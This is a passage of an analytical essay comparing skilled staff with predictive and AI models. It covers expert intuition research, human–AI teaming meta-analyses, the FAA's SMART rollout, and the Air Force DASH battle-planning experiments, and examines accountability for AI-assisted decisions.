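The psychologist James Shanteau compared how well experienced people perform in different occupations. As Kahneman and Klein summarise his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks and poor at others. The occupations with good results tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, and to deal with things that stay still while the expert looks at them.

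*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) used this pattern to explain why researchers disagreed so much about experts. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at people in fields like physics. Goldberg's clinicians and the professors who rated students for Dawes did the kind of work that, according to Shanteau, experts tend to do badly. Their results are therefore weak evidence about grain inspectors, and not much better evidence about controllers.

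The table applies the two conditions to four jobs. "Joint" planning means planning for more than one armed service at once.

| Job | How regular is it? | Practice and feedback | Trust judgement more on | Trust judgement less on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | High. Aircraft obey physics and procedures, though wind and pilots' responses vary | Frequent practice. Results come within minutes | Everyday conflicts | Rare emergencies |
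| Firefighting | Fairly high | Years of fires and drills. Results come within minutes | House fires | Unfamiliar buildings and industrial fires |
| Tax inspection | High for the figures, lower for signs of fraud | Many cases, but slow and partial results | Checking accounts | Guessing who is hiding income |
| Joint military planning | Good moves improve the odds, but an enemy reacts | Few real operations, and no result for rejected plans | Parts that staff rehearse often, such as moving supplies | How an enemy will respond over months |

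Kahneman and Klein describe firefighting as fairly regular, and warfare as regular but very uncertain, like poker. They also report Shanteau's view that auditors do well with hard data, such as money owed to a firm, and may do much worse with soft data, such as signs of fraud. Tax inspectors do similar work, and their feedback is incomplete. An inspector who finds nothing wrong may not know whether the taxpayer was honest or good at hiding money, and learns nothing about returns that nobody inspected.

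Controllers get the best feedback of the four, but it too can mislead, because aircraft may stay apart even when nobody has ensured it, as happened with Hawk. Controllers and fire commanders also watch situations that keep changing, which Shanteau counted as a disadvantage.

Planners can make up for the shortage of real operations with exercises, if somebody keeps and studies the results. In Small Wars Journal, a writer with more than twenty years' service describes training evaluations on paper forms that usually end up crumpled in a pocket. The forms record only "go" or "no-go", so they don't show whether a unit passed easily or barely, or whether it is improving. They cover the training of units, not planning staffs, but an organisation that loses its units' results may well be careless with its planners' results too.

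When staff can't test a plan, Kahneman and Klein recommend checking their confidence in it with a premortem, a method Klein devised. The team imagines that the plan has failed disastrously, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. The method is based on a finding that people come up with more criticisms when they are told an outcome is certain. It also helps members voice doubts they might have kept to themselves once the group had committed to the plan.

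### Models like regular work too

The ratings above show where staff are worth trusting, but not whether they will outperform a model. The obvious objection to Klein is that models also learn best from a regular environment with quick feedback. If controllers can learn which signs matter from thousands of conflicts, a program can learn it from millions. Where there is little for either to learn from, staff have no skill that would justify choosing them over a model.

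Kahneman and Klein concede that algorithms clearly outperform people in both very irregular and very regular settings. In very irregular settings, algorithms detect weak signs that people miss. In very regular ones, such as running trains between airport terminals, which can be done without drivers, people know what to do but occasionally lapse. Trained staff have the best chance of matching or beating algorithms in settings between these extremes.

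A model needs conditions similar to those a person needs, plus some others. Kahneman and Klein list confidence in the choice of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little risk that conditions will change and make the algorithm obsolete. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) makes the last point about medicine, arguing that a predictive model presupposes a setting that is predictable and does not shift unexpectedly.

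A child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, and a nurse can learn from a sign that no one has written down. So even in work that follows regular patterns, trained staff may have an advantage over a model if the useful signs are missing from the records, cases are few, or the situation has changed since someone built the model.

### What staff may notice

In one incident that Klein and colleagues collected, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the heart of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was intensely hot and oddly quiet. The officer didn't know what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer put the decision down to a "sixth sense". The researchers thought that the heat, the quiet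 and the water's weak effect didn't fit any fire the officer knew. Such a mismatch prompted three of the 127 decisions made by recognition.

Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to see that a case is abnormal as a sign of real expertise. A program that must sort every conflict into one of 36 types cannot flag a conflict that fits none of them unless its designers add that option, which they can do. People also raise false alarms, and an officer is more likely to tell researchers about an evacuation before a collapse than about one where the floor held. Meehl's point about broken legs applies here, although failing to evacuate may kill the crew, which is worse than losing a house to a needless evacuation.

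Staff can also see when the goal has to change. Another commander found a fire climbing a laundry chute from the basement of an apartment building and sent a hose to the second floor to hit it from above, but the fire had already passed the third. Then he noticed smoke coming from the eaves at the front and realised the fire must have reached the fourth floor and spread along the hall. He stopped fighting the fire and started getting people out. He called for more crews and made the front stairs, which hadn't mattered until then, a priority. An optimiser set up to contain the fire would have kept looking for the best place to put the hose. Its designers could include both aims, but only if they had thought of this situation beforehand and decided how much each aim should count.

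Other signs never reach a computer. During a fire at a plastics factory, a crew on the roof reported that part of it felt spongy. A beginner might think any roof feels spongy, so the commander climbed up and walked on it himself, then ordered everybody off. He had also noticed that the smoke was not turning white, which it should do within a minute of water reaching the heart of a fire. Using signs like these would raise a judge's C in the lens model equation.

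Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests detected them. At first the nurses could not explain how, so researchers asked them about particular babies and listed the signs they had used. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers wrote a course for new staff. This is probably the best evidence for Klein's view that experts know more than the records contain. However, experts' advantage over a formula can shrink once the signs are listed and nurses record them, because the formula can then use them too.

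### Klein's reply, and newer ones

Klein disputes the comparisons behind this objection. Garfield's *Knowledge Management Thought Leaders Part 88* reproduces his criticisms of a machine-learning program for cardiac problems in emergency departments. The program learned from what happened to patients, but the physicians seldom found out, because patients go home or to a ward and test results may arrive after the shift has ended. Klein thinks this difference in feedback makes the comparison unfair.

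That is a fair complaint about what the study proves, but it doesn't give a hospital good reason to prefer its doctors' current intuition. By Kahneman and Klein's own test, people without feedback have had little chance to become skilled. Klein's argument supports giving physicians feedback on results and then repeating the comparison.

Klein also pointed out that the program had 16,405 variables that the physicians never saw. It predicted best with 224 of them but did nearly as well with about 20, which Klein thought few enough to teach to physicians. That may be right, but Dawes would still use a formula to combine the variables.

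Klein's most interesting charge is "smuggled expertise". The program drew on medical records, and Klein suspected that much of the information in them reflected the staff's judgement. If so, the model depended on the staff's skill, and a hospital that replaced the staff would lose information the model needs. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* similarly distinguishes data that a clinician's decisions create, such as notes and prescriptions, from direct readings of the body, such as scans. A model that learns from the first kind may only be "looking over the shoulder" of the doctor.

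Models can depend on trained staff to supply their cues. This is a strong reason to keep staff, but a weak reason to let them make the final choice, because they may supply good cues and still combine them badly, as the cancer doctors in Dawes's example did.

Klein has kept up the argument as language models have improved. In Psychology Today's *The Difference Between Expertise and Experts* (2025), Klein described a "war" on expertise and argued that those waging it overlook key strengths of skilled people. The most vigorous are information technologists who think generative AI is good enough for complex tasks and often more competent than skilled people. A March 2026 interview, *How to Decide* (Bounce! Conversations with Larry Weeks, 2026), covered tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily put into words. The programme notes call it a layer that AI "can't scrape". The nurses' list of signs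 suggests that patient interviewers can get some of it into words, and a camera could record the colour of smoke, but the feel of a roof is harder to capture.

The same interview covered the concern that people who hand their decisions to AI may lose the skill to make them, which matters even if staff are not better than models today. Generative AI lets beginners produce work that used to require a long apprenticeship. In the *Journal of Expertise*, Rousse and Scapini ask where the next experts will come from if this erodes the experience that forms expert intuition. By Kahneman and Klein's account, practice is one of the two conditions for reliable intuition, and staff who no longer choose tactics lose that practice. An employer could then have a model that does better on ordinary conflicts but no staff who would notice a warning sign such as the house being too quiet.

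## The case for staff who decide with a model's advice

An employer who wants a model's accuracy but fears losing skilled staff can keep both by having staff decide after they see the model's recommendation. People who defend this arrangement expect better decisions, because staff and models make different mistakes and can correct each other. They also want a person to answer for the choice. Experiments can test whether the decisions are better, but having someone accountable might justify the arrangement even if the decisions were slightly worse.

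### Different mistakes

In the thousand invented cases, someone who always knew whether to believe staff or the model would get 100 more right than the model alone. All 100 are among the 250 cases where staff and the model disagree.

The amount a referee could gain depends on how many mistakes staff and the model share. In the table, staff stay at 800 and the model at 850, and only the number of cases that both get wrong changes.

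| Both wrong | Disagreements | Always following the model | Perfect referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 290 | 850 | 970 |
| 50 | 250 | 850 | 950 |
| 100 | 150 | 850 | 900 |
| 150 | 50 | 850 | 850 |

The top row shows what we would expect if the mistakes were unrelated, with staff also wrong in 20% of the 150 cases the model gets wrong. In the bottom row, staff miss every case that the model misses, so even a perfect referee can't improve on the model. The most accurate model is therefore not always the best adviser. A model that is right in only 800 cases but shares 20 mistakes with the staff would let a perfect referee get 980 right.

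There is some reason to expect staff and models to make different mistakes. Goldberg's clinicians erred partly because they were tired or distracted, which doesn't happen to a formula. A formula errs when it lacks a fact that staff can see, such as a spongy roof. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may go wrong together if both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. Hawk's developers wrote its rules after interviewing controllers, so it probably shares some of their blind spots. Falcon searches for a path from a stated goal, so its mistakes probably overlap less with the controllers'.

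The referee also has to know whom to believe. Someone who tossed a coin in each of the 250 disagreements would finish with about 825 right, which is worse than always following the model. But a good referee may not need special insight. Suppose 180 of the disagreements are ordinary, and in these the model is right 135 times and the staff 45 times. The other 70 are unusual, and in these the staff are right 55 times and the model 15 times. Following the model in the ordinary cases and the staff in the unusual ones gets 190 of the 250 right, or 890 in total. In repeated work, an employer can find a rule like this by counting who was right more often in each type of past case.

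Staff and a model can also answer independently, with a formula weighing the two answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. Meehl's school could readily accept this method, because the human judgement becomes one more cue. But staff no longer make the final decision, so an employer who also wants a responsible person to make the choice can't adopt the method as it stands.

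### When people see the advice and decide

In most workplaces, the person who receives a model's advice also decides whether to follow it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known test of this arrangement. It reviewed experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. Of 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, 74 met its criteria. These reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes comparing the combination with people alone or AI alone.

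The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means that people with AI did better than the alternative in that row.

| People with AI compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
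|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

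On average, people did better with AI than without it, which is called augmentation. But there was no synergy, because the stronger of the two working alone had better measured results, on average, than the pair working together. The experiments were very different, though, and the results in the last two rows go in opposite directions.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the reversal with one set of experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

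If the mistakes of people and AI had been unrelated, someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Participants came within 5 points of that on the birds but fell 19 points short on the reviews. Unless the mistakes on the reviews overlapped heavily, participants missed a large possible gain there.

Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that someone who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at judging when to trust it. That is plausible, but Vaccaro and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. Another possibility is that people favour their own first opinion whether or not they are better than the AI, which hurts their results little on birds and a lot on hotel reviews. Either explanation implies trouble in the thousand cases, where the model is stronger. Staff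 who saw its recommendations would probably finish between 800 and 850.

Choosing a tactic is a decision task in this analysis, because people pick from a limited set of options. In creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues think combinations of people and AI do better at creation tasks because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. Drafting a military plan may be closer to a creation task than choosing between a turn and a climb is. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

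Many designers hope that people will trust a model more wisely if its advice comes with reasons or a confidence level. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from either. They suggest that researchers instead assign people and models the parts of a task that each does better. Only three of the experiments had divided the work in advance. Their average was +0.22, but the estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

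The overall shortfall of 0.23 is a poor guide to any particular job, because chance explains almost none of the variation between the results. The true shortfall is also probably a little smaller, because the analysis compares the combination with whichever party scored higher, and the higher score is more likely to be a lucky one. The analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, where combining them may help most. However, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that any journal bias would favour successes, so unpublished studies are unlikely to make the combination look better.

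### Newer models, similar results

The experiments ended in mid-2023, and most used AI that classified or predicted rather than the generative kind people now talk to. There were hints of improvement even then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they built a set of AI agents that search for papers, decide which to include, extract the numbers and update the averages as new work appears. By 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an average effect size of 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

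The shortfall rests on much less evidence than the gain, because only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Without the experiments that looked like outliers, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. The use of AI agents is a smaller worry, because a second agent, using a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the later ones, and found no wrong numbers in 30 papers. A bigger limitation for choosing tactics is that the collection excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which many control rooms and inspectors would use. It also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which appear well after the models they test.

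AI helped people most where the AI alone outperformed the people alone. As a model improves, staff who use it will probably outperform staff who don't by a wider margin, but find it harder to improve on what the model does alone. Experiments in which people and AI did different parts of the task had better results relative to both people alone and AI alone. But the researchers compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they treat this last finding as an idea to test.

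### Giving people a fair chance to learn

Berger and colleagues think these experiments underrate people because participants have no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Under those conditions, participants can't find out when the AI is reliable. Controllers see far more cases, and in repeated work they could learn where a model tends to go wrong.

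Only 10 of the 74 studies gave people any feedback on results. With feedback, people and AI together beat whichever of the two did better alone by 0.12 on average, and without it they fell short by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its advice, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help only people who can check whether the advice turned out right.

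The evidence is suggestive at best. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other study features recorded in the earlier analysis, and the pattern remained. In three studies with results for each decision, people learned over time to side with a better AI only when they had useful signs to guide them.

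An employer can also change the advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) cite a 2021 review of 53 articles in which people with an algorithm's help did best in only 16. McLaughlin and Spiess think one reason is that designers build a model to make the best decision itself, as though staff would simply carry it out.

In one example, a company's managers interview job applicants. The managers have private information from the interviews, and the company's algorithm has data that they don't see. The algorithm can recommend hiring, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. A manager who feels certain after the interview will ignore the recommendation, so it matters only when the manager is unsure. The company should therefore choose the recommendation that works best in those cases, which may differ from the best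 one for all applicants. Where managers usually judge better than the algorithm, it can make no recommendation, to avoid steering them away from a good decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this online, with each participant making 25 hiring decisions. Participants received recommendations from randomly assigned algorithms. The best results came from an algorithm that assumed people would follow it only when they were uncertain. Participants who used it beat both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone, so synergy is possible when a person makes the final choice. However, the applicants were invented, and an employer would have to learn when its own staff are unsure and how they respond to advice before it could use such an algorithm.

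### The chess teams

Phillip Buckendorf, whose company builds the FAA's SMART software, told KUNR that it works like a chess tool, letting traffic managers see four or five moves ahead. Chess players have used computers this way, and for some years a player working with a computer was stronger than either alone.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer during the games, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books* that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

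In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Kasparov recalled that teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who ran three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs to look deeply at the right positions, which he thought mattered more than being good at chess. It was one tournament, but it became the favourite example of people who believed in working with machines.

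The advantage didn't last, because programs kept improving and players found fewer mistakes to correct. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs. By then, a person who overruled a leading program in an ordinary position usually chose a worse move. Freestyle tournaments faded away. Correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, still exists, but its leading players draw most of their games.

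Chess suits computers unusually well because both sides can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Unlike grandmasters, controllers and fire commanders have private information that could improve a model's calculations, so they may still have something to contribute long after the model has become more accurate than they are. But the example of the chess teams suggests that an employer who measured synergy five years ago should measure it again.

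### Someone to answer for the choice

If a tactic goes badly wrong, the people it harmed will want someone to explain it. A controller can give reasons, accept blame, retrain or lose a licence, but a model can't be penalised, and people may be unable to follow how a learned model reached its answer. On this view, a trained person should make the final decision, whether or not this leads to a better choice. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that how much people with a model outperform people alone is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

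An employer can calculate how many extra mistakes come from having a responsible person decide. Suppose staff who see the model's recommendations are right in 830 of the thousand cases, 30 more than they would get right alone but 20 fewer than the model. Having them decide then means 20 more mistakes per thousand decisions than following the model. People might gladly accept that if each mistake causes a few minutes of delay, but if the mistakes are collisions, keeping a person in charge would need to be justified.

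One objection is that someone can be responsible without approving every tactic. When a driverless train crashes, the railway and the manufacturer have to answer for it, because they chose the system, tested it and decided how it should behave. The same could hold for a model that resolves conflicts between aircraft. In the Denver bullet case, the policymakers were answerable for the aims and the weights, and a sum then determined which bullet was chosen. But someone who approves a model can't foresee every case, and a person on the spot can take responsibility for the ones that nobody planned for.

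People may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. Staff could be in this position if they must approve a recommendation every few seconds, with no time or information to check it, or if their attention slips because supervising a reliable model is dull. To be fairly held responsible, a person needs enough time, relevant facts, training in how the model fails, and real freedom to reject its advice.

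### SMART and its critics

The FAA's launch of SMART shows how much these conditions can matter. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the software as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. The traffic managers who receive its suggestions have more time to consider them than a controller with two aircraft converging would.

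The FAA's SMART tool illustrates the case for this kind of advice. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the agency, told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. Nineteen flights bound for Reagan National Airport, near Washington, had to divert. Bedford thought SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around the storm. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA said on 10 November that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since September, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. We can't tell from those figures whether the managers improved on SMART's suggestions without knowing which ones they rejected and what would have happened otherwise.

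Critics have said little against the principle that people should decide, but they doubt that the FAA has prepared people to do it. In Common Dreams' *FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs*, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, said he had learned on the day of the launch that controllers had not helped design the system or received training on it. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to its effect on controllers. The union's president, Nick Daniels, had said before the launch that "Humans will separate airplanes", according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

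Dave Riley, a retired controller, was less worried. He told WWNO that SMART would be "another tool in the toolbox", since controllers would still keep aircraft apart. He doubted it would do much to ease the shortage of controllers, many of whom work compulsory overtime.

In October, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the tool. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes their letter, which said frontline workers had heard of the launch "mere days in advance or not at all". April McClain Delaney, who helped lead the letter, wanted the FAA to explain "who is accountable when something goes wrong". Saying that a human decides is only a partial answer, because if a bad route came from a faulty forecast, the manager who accepted it, the local leaders who reviewed it, the FAA and the software company could each blame another.

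The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 of its en route centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats wrote to ask what data justified the expansion and how the agency measures the reliability and use of SMART's recommendations. Ryan reports that they also raised concerns about possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. The letter mentioned a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, but the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause of the telecommunications failure that led to the halt.

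Bedford told the lawmakers on 1 December that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, and that it was separate from the systems controllers use. He named no benchmarks when asked which ones would show whether SMART had been ready to expand. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transport committee, said that if SMART left controllers' procedures unchanged, aviation unions should be confirming it, but "we are hearing the opposite".

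A tool's promoters also have a practical reason to leave the decision with staff, who may not use the tool otherwise. Alaska Airlines' dispatchers, who plan its flights, already use similar software from the same company. Bret Peyton of the airline says in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that it took a while to convince them the software was a decision aid and wouldn't "run rogue".

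### Human involvement in military decisions

Governments make the same promise about war, in much vaguer terms. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times quotes him in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

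The only detailed account is Bessent's. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI to ensure that it is always under human control. That account doesn't mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

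Bessent's wording would permit almost any arrangement between staff and models. A human would still be involved if a commander approved the launch of an operation and left a model to choose every tactic after that, or if a planning staff received one recommended plan and had ten minutes to accept it. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

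An earlier understanding was narrower and clearer. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. That is a single decision, whereas a "major military operation" contains thousands, and the two governments have yet to say which of them a model may make.

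## Staff and software set the same planning and control problems

Before deciding which military choices a model may make, a government would want to see how its planners and the model handle the same problems. The US Air Force has tried this in simulated battles. Researchers in Britain have tested programs on the exercises used to examine trainee air traffic controllers, and Amazon has replayed warehouse managers' decisions in a simulator.

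### The Air Force's planning sprints

In the Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software companies and a team of military programmers work for two weeks in a Las Vegas office alongside air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The programmers build a tool for one step of the battle managers' work, and the battle managers try it in a simulated battle.

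DASH-1, in April 2025, covered working out what forces could do about something on the battlefield, such as strike, rescue or resupply it. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team, on the first results. Decisions took about a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the staff had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon said its errors were "on par with human error".

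The battle managers had the software only on their second run, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The reported time is for staff working with the software, but the solutions and errors are the software's own, so the figures don't show whether the staff made better choices. If "on par" means that the same share of answers was wrong, three times as many solutions came with about three times as many mistakes for someone to catch.

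In DASH-2, in July 2025, staff and software each had to match the best available weapon to each target. Staff working in the usual way produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude gave these figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and added that some of the software's plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He thought two weeks was too short to build in the necessary checks.

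The Air Force's official account is more favorable to the software. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised this to over 90%. At the 70% rate, about 90 of every 300 solutions would be faulty, and a crew with three minutes per problem could not find them all. But Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over as the team's director, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the tools also ranked their solutions. Neither account gives the share of top-ranked solutions that were sound, which matters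 more than the overall rate.

The size of the speed-up depends on how it is measured. Breaking Defense compared plans per second and got a factor of 400, while Ohlund put it at sixteen. The difference between eight seconds and a minute hardly matters if a person then needs several minutes to check the plan for mistakes like the one about cloud.

### Where the 97% and the 48% come from

In DASH-3, in September 2025, staff and software had to plan whole courses of action, each a sequence of moves with the fuel, routes, timing and supporting aircraft to carry it out. Six companies and the military programmers built tools, and American, Canadian and British staff took part. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, staff typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best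 tool's plans met that standard.

The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the staff as a whole. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores slightly overstates its accuracy. For example, if seven tools each had an 85% chance of getting any given plan right and each produced 30 plans, the top score would average about 93% through luck alone. This effect is much too small to explain the 49-point gap, but it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or a typical tool with a typical crew.

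Ohlund described more important differences in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. He had deliberately taken the staff "outside of their comfort zone". They had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. They were used to real performance data on classified networks, but here they had unclassified approximations. The organisers also deliberately put them under stress to make the conditions realistic.

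Staff and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets on how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Once the timed exercise began, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. But the company with the winning tool had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, and the staff had no equivalent help. A lookup table that let them find the right figure in one click might have raised their score considerably. Testing staff with such a table would show how much of the gap between them and the software came from memory and how much from judgement.

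DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence about staff doing the job they trained for. Kahneman and Klein would not have expected skilled intuition from people with no practice at these problems. It is better evidence about a situation that planners may well face, because a large war could force air staff to use ships, satellites and jammers they know little about. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A tool could be useful if it suggested a satellite to someone who would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft, even if it were no better than that person at ordinary air tasks.

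Weather is another reason for caution. Claude's example of a faulty DASH-2 plan involved cloud. The simulator in DASH-3 could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Unless they also announced cloud over a target, the experiment could not show whether the tools would repeat the earlier mistake. Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan that ignores the weather could easily look sensible.

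### What the Air Force has not reported

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the DASH-3 percentages cover, who scored them, or whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. There is also no score for the other tools.

The number of plans is probably the smallest of these problems. If the percentages are simple shares rounded to whole numbers, the best tool must have produced at least 29 plans and the staff at least 21. Even with so few plans, equally good planners would almost never differ this much by chance. But several plans for one planning problem may be variations on the same idea that succeed or fail together, so the number of different planning problems matters more than the number of plans.

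The scoring matters more, because scorers who knew a plan came from the new software might look harder for faults in it, or go easy on it because they wanted the project to succeed. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* covers a September 2024 forerunner of DASH-3 on the same planning step, in which members of the team that ran the experiment assessed the tools' speed, correctness and completeness. Cannon said at the time that the results "certainly exceeded human ability", but that the data were not yet good enough for a final claim. If DASH-3 was scored the same way, the people responsible for the project marked both the staff's and the software's work.

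The published results also omit how good the plans were after staff had worked on the software's suggestions. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist on the project, predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together would outperform either working alone. The DASH figures do not test for this synergy. If 97% of the best tool's plans really are viable, staff who review them can raise that rate by at most three percentage points. Staff might still choose the better of two viable plans, but a score that counts only whether a plan would work does not measure that improvement.

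An experiment at Nellis Air Force Base in June 2025 came closer to a direct comparison of choices. Targeting staff developed courses of action without the AI application, and observers compared these with the application's suggestions. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation*, mentions differences that reflected the staff's intuition, experience and awareness of the situation, but gives no scores. The full report was for Air Force leaders.

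### The trials of 2026

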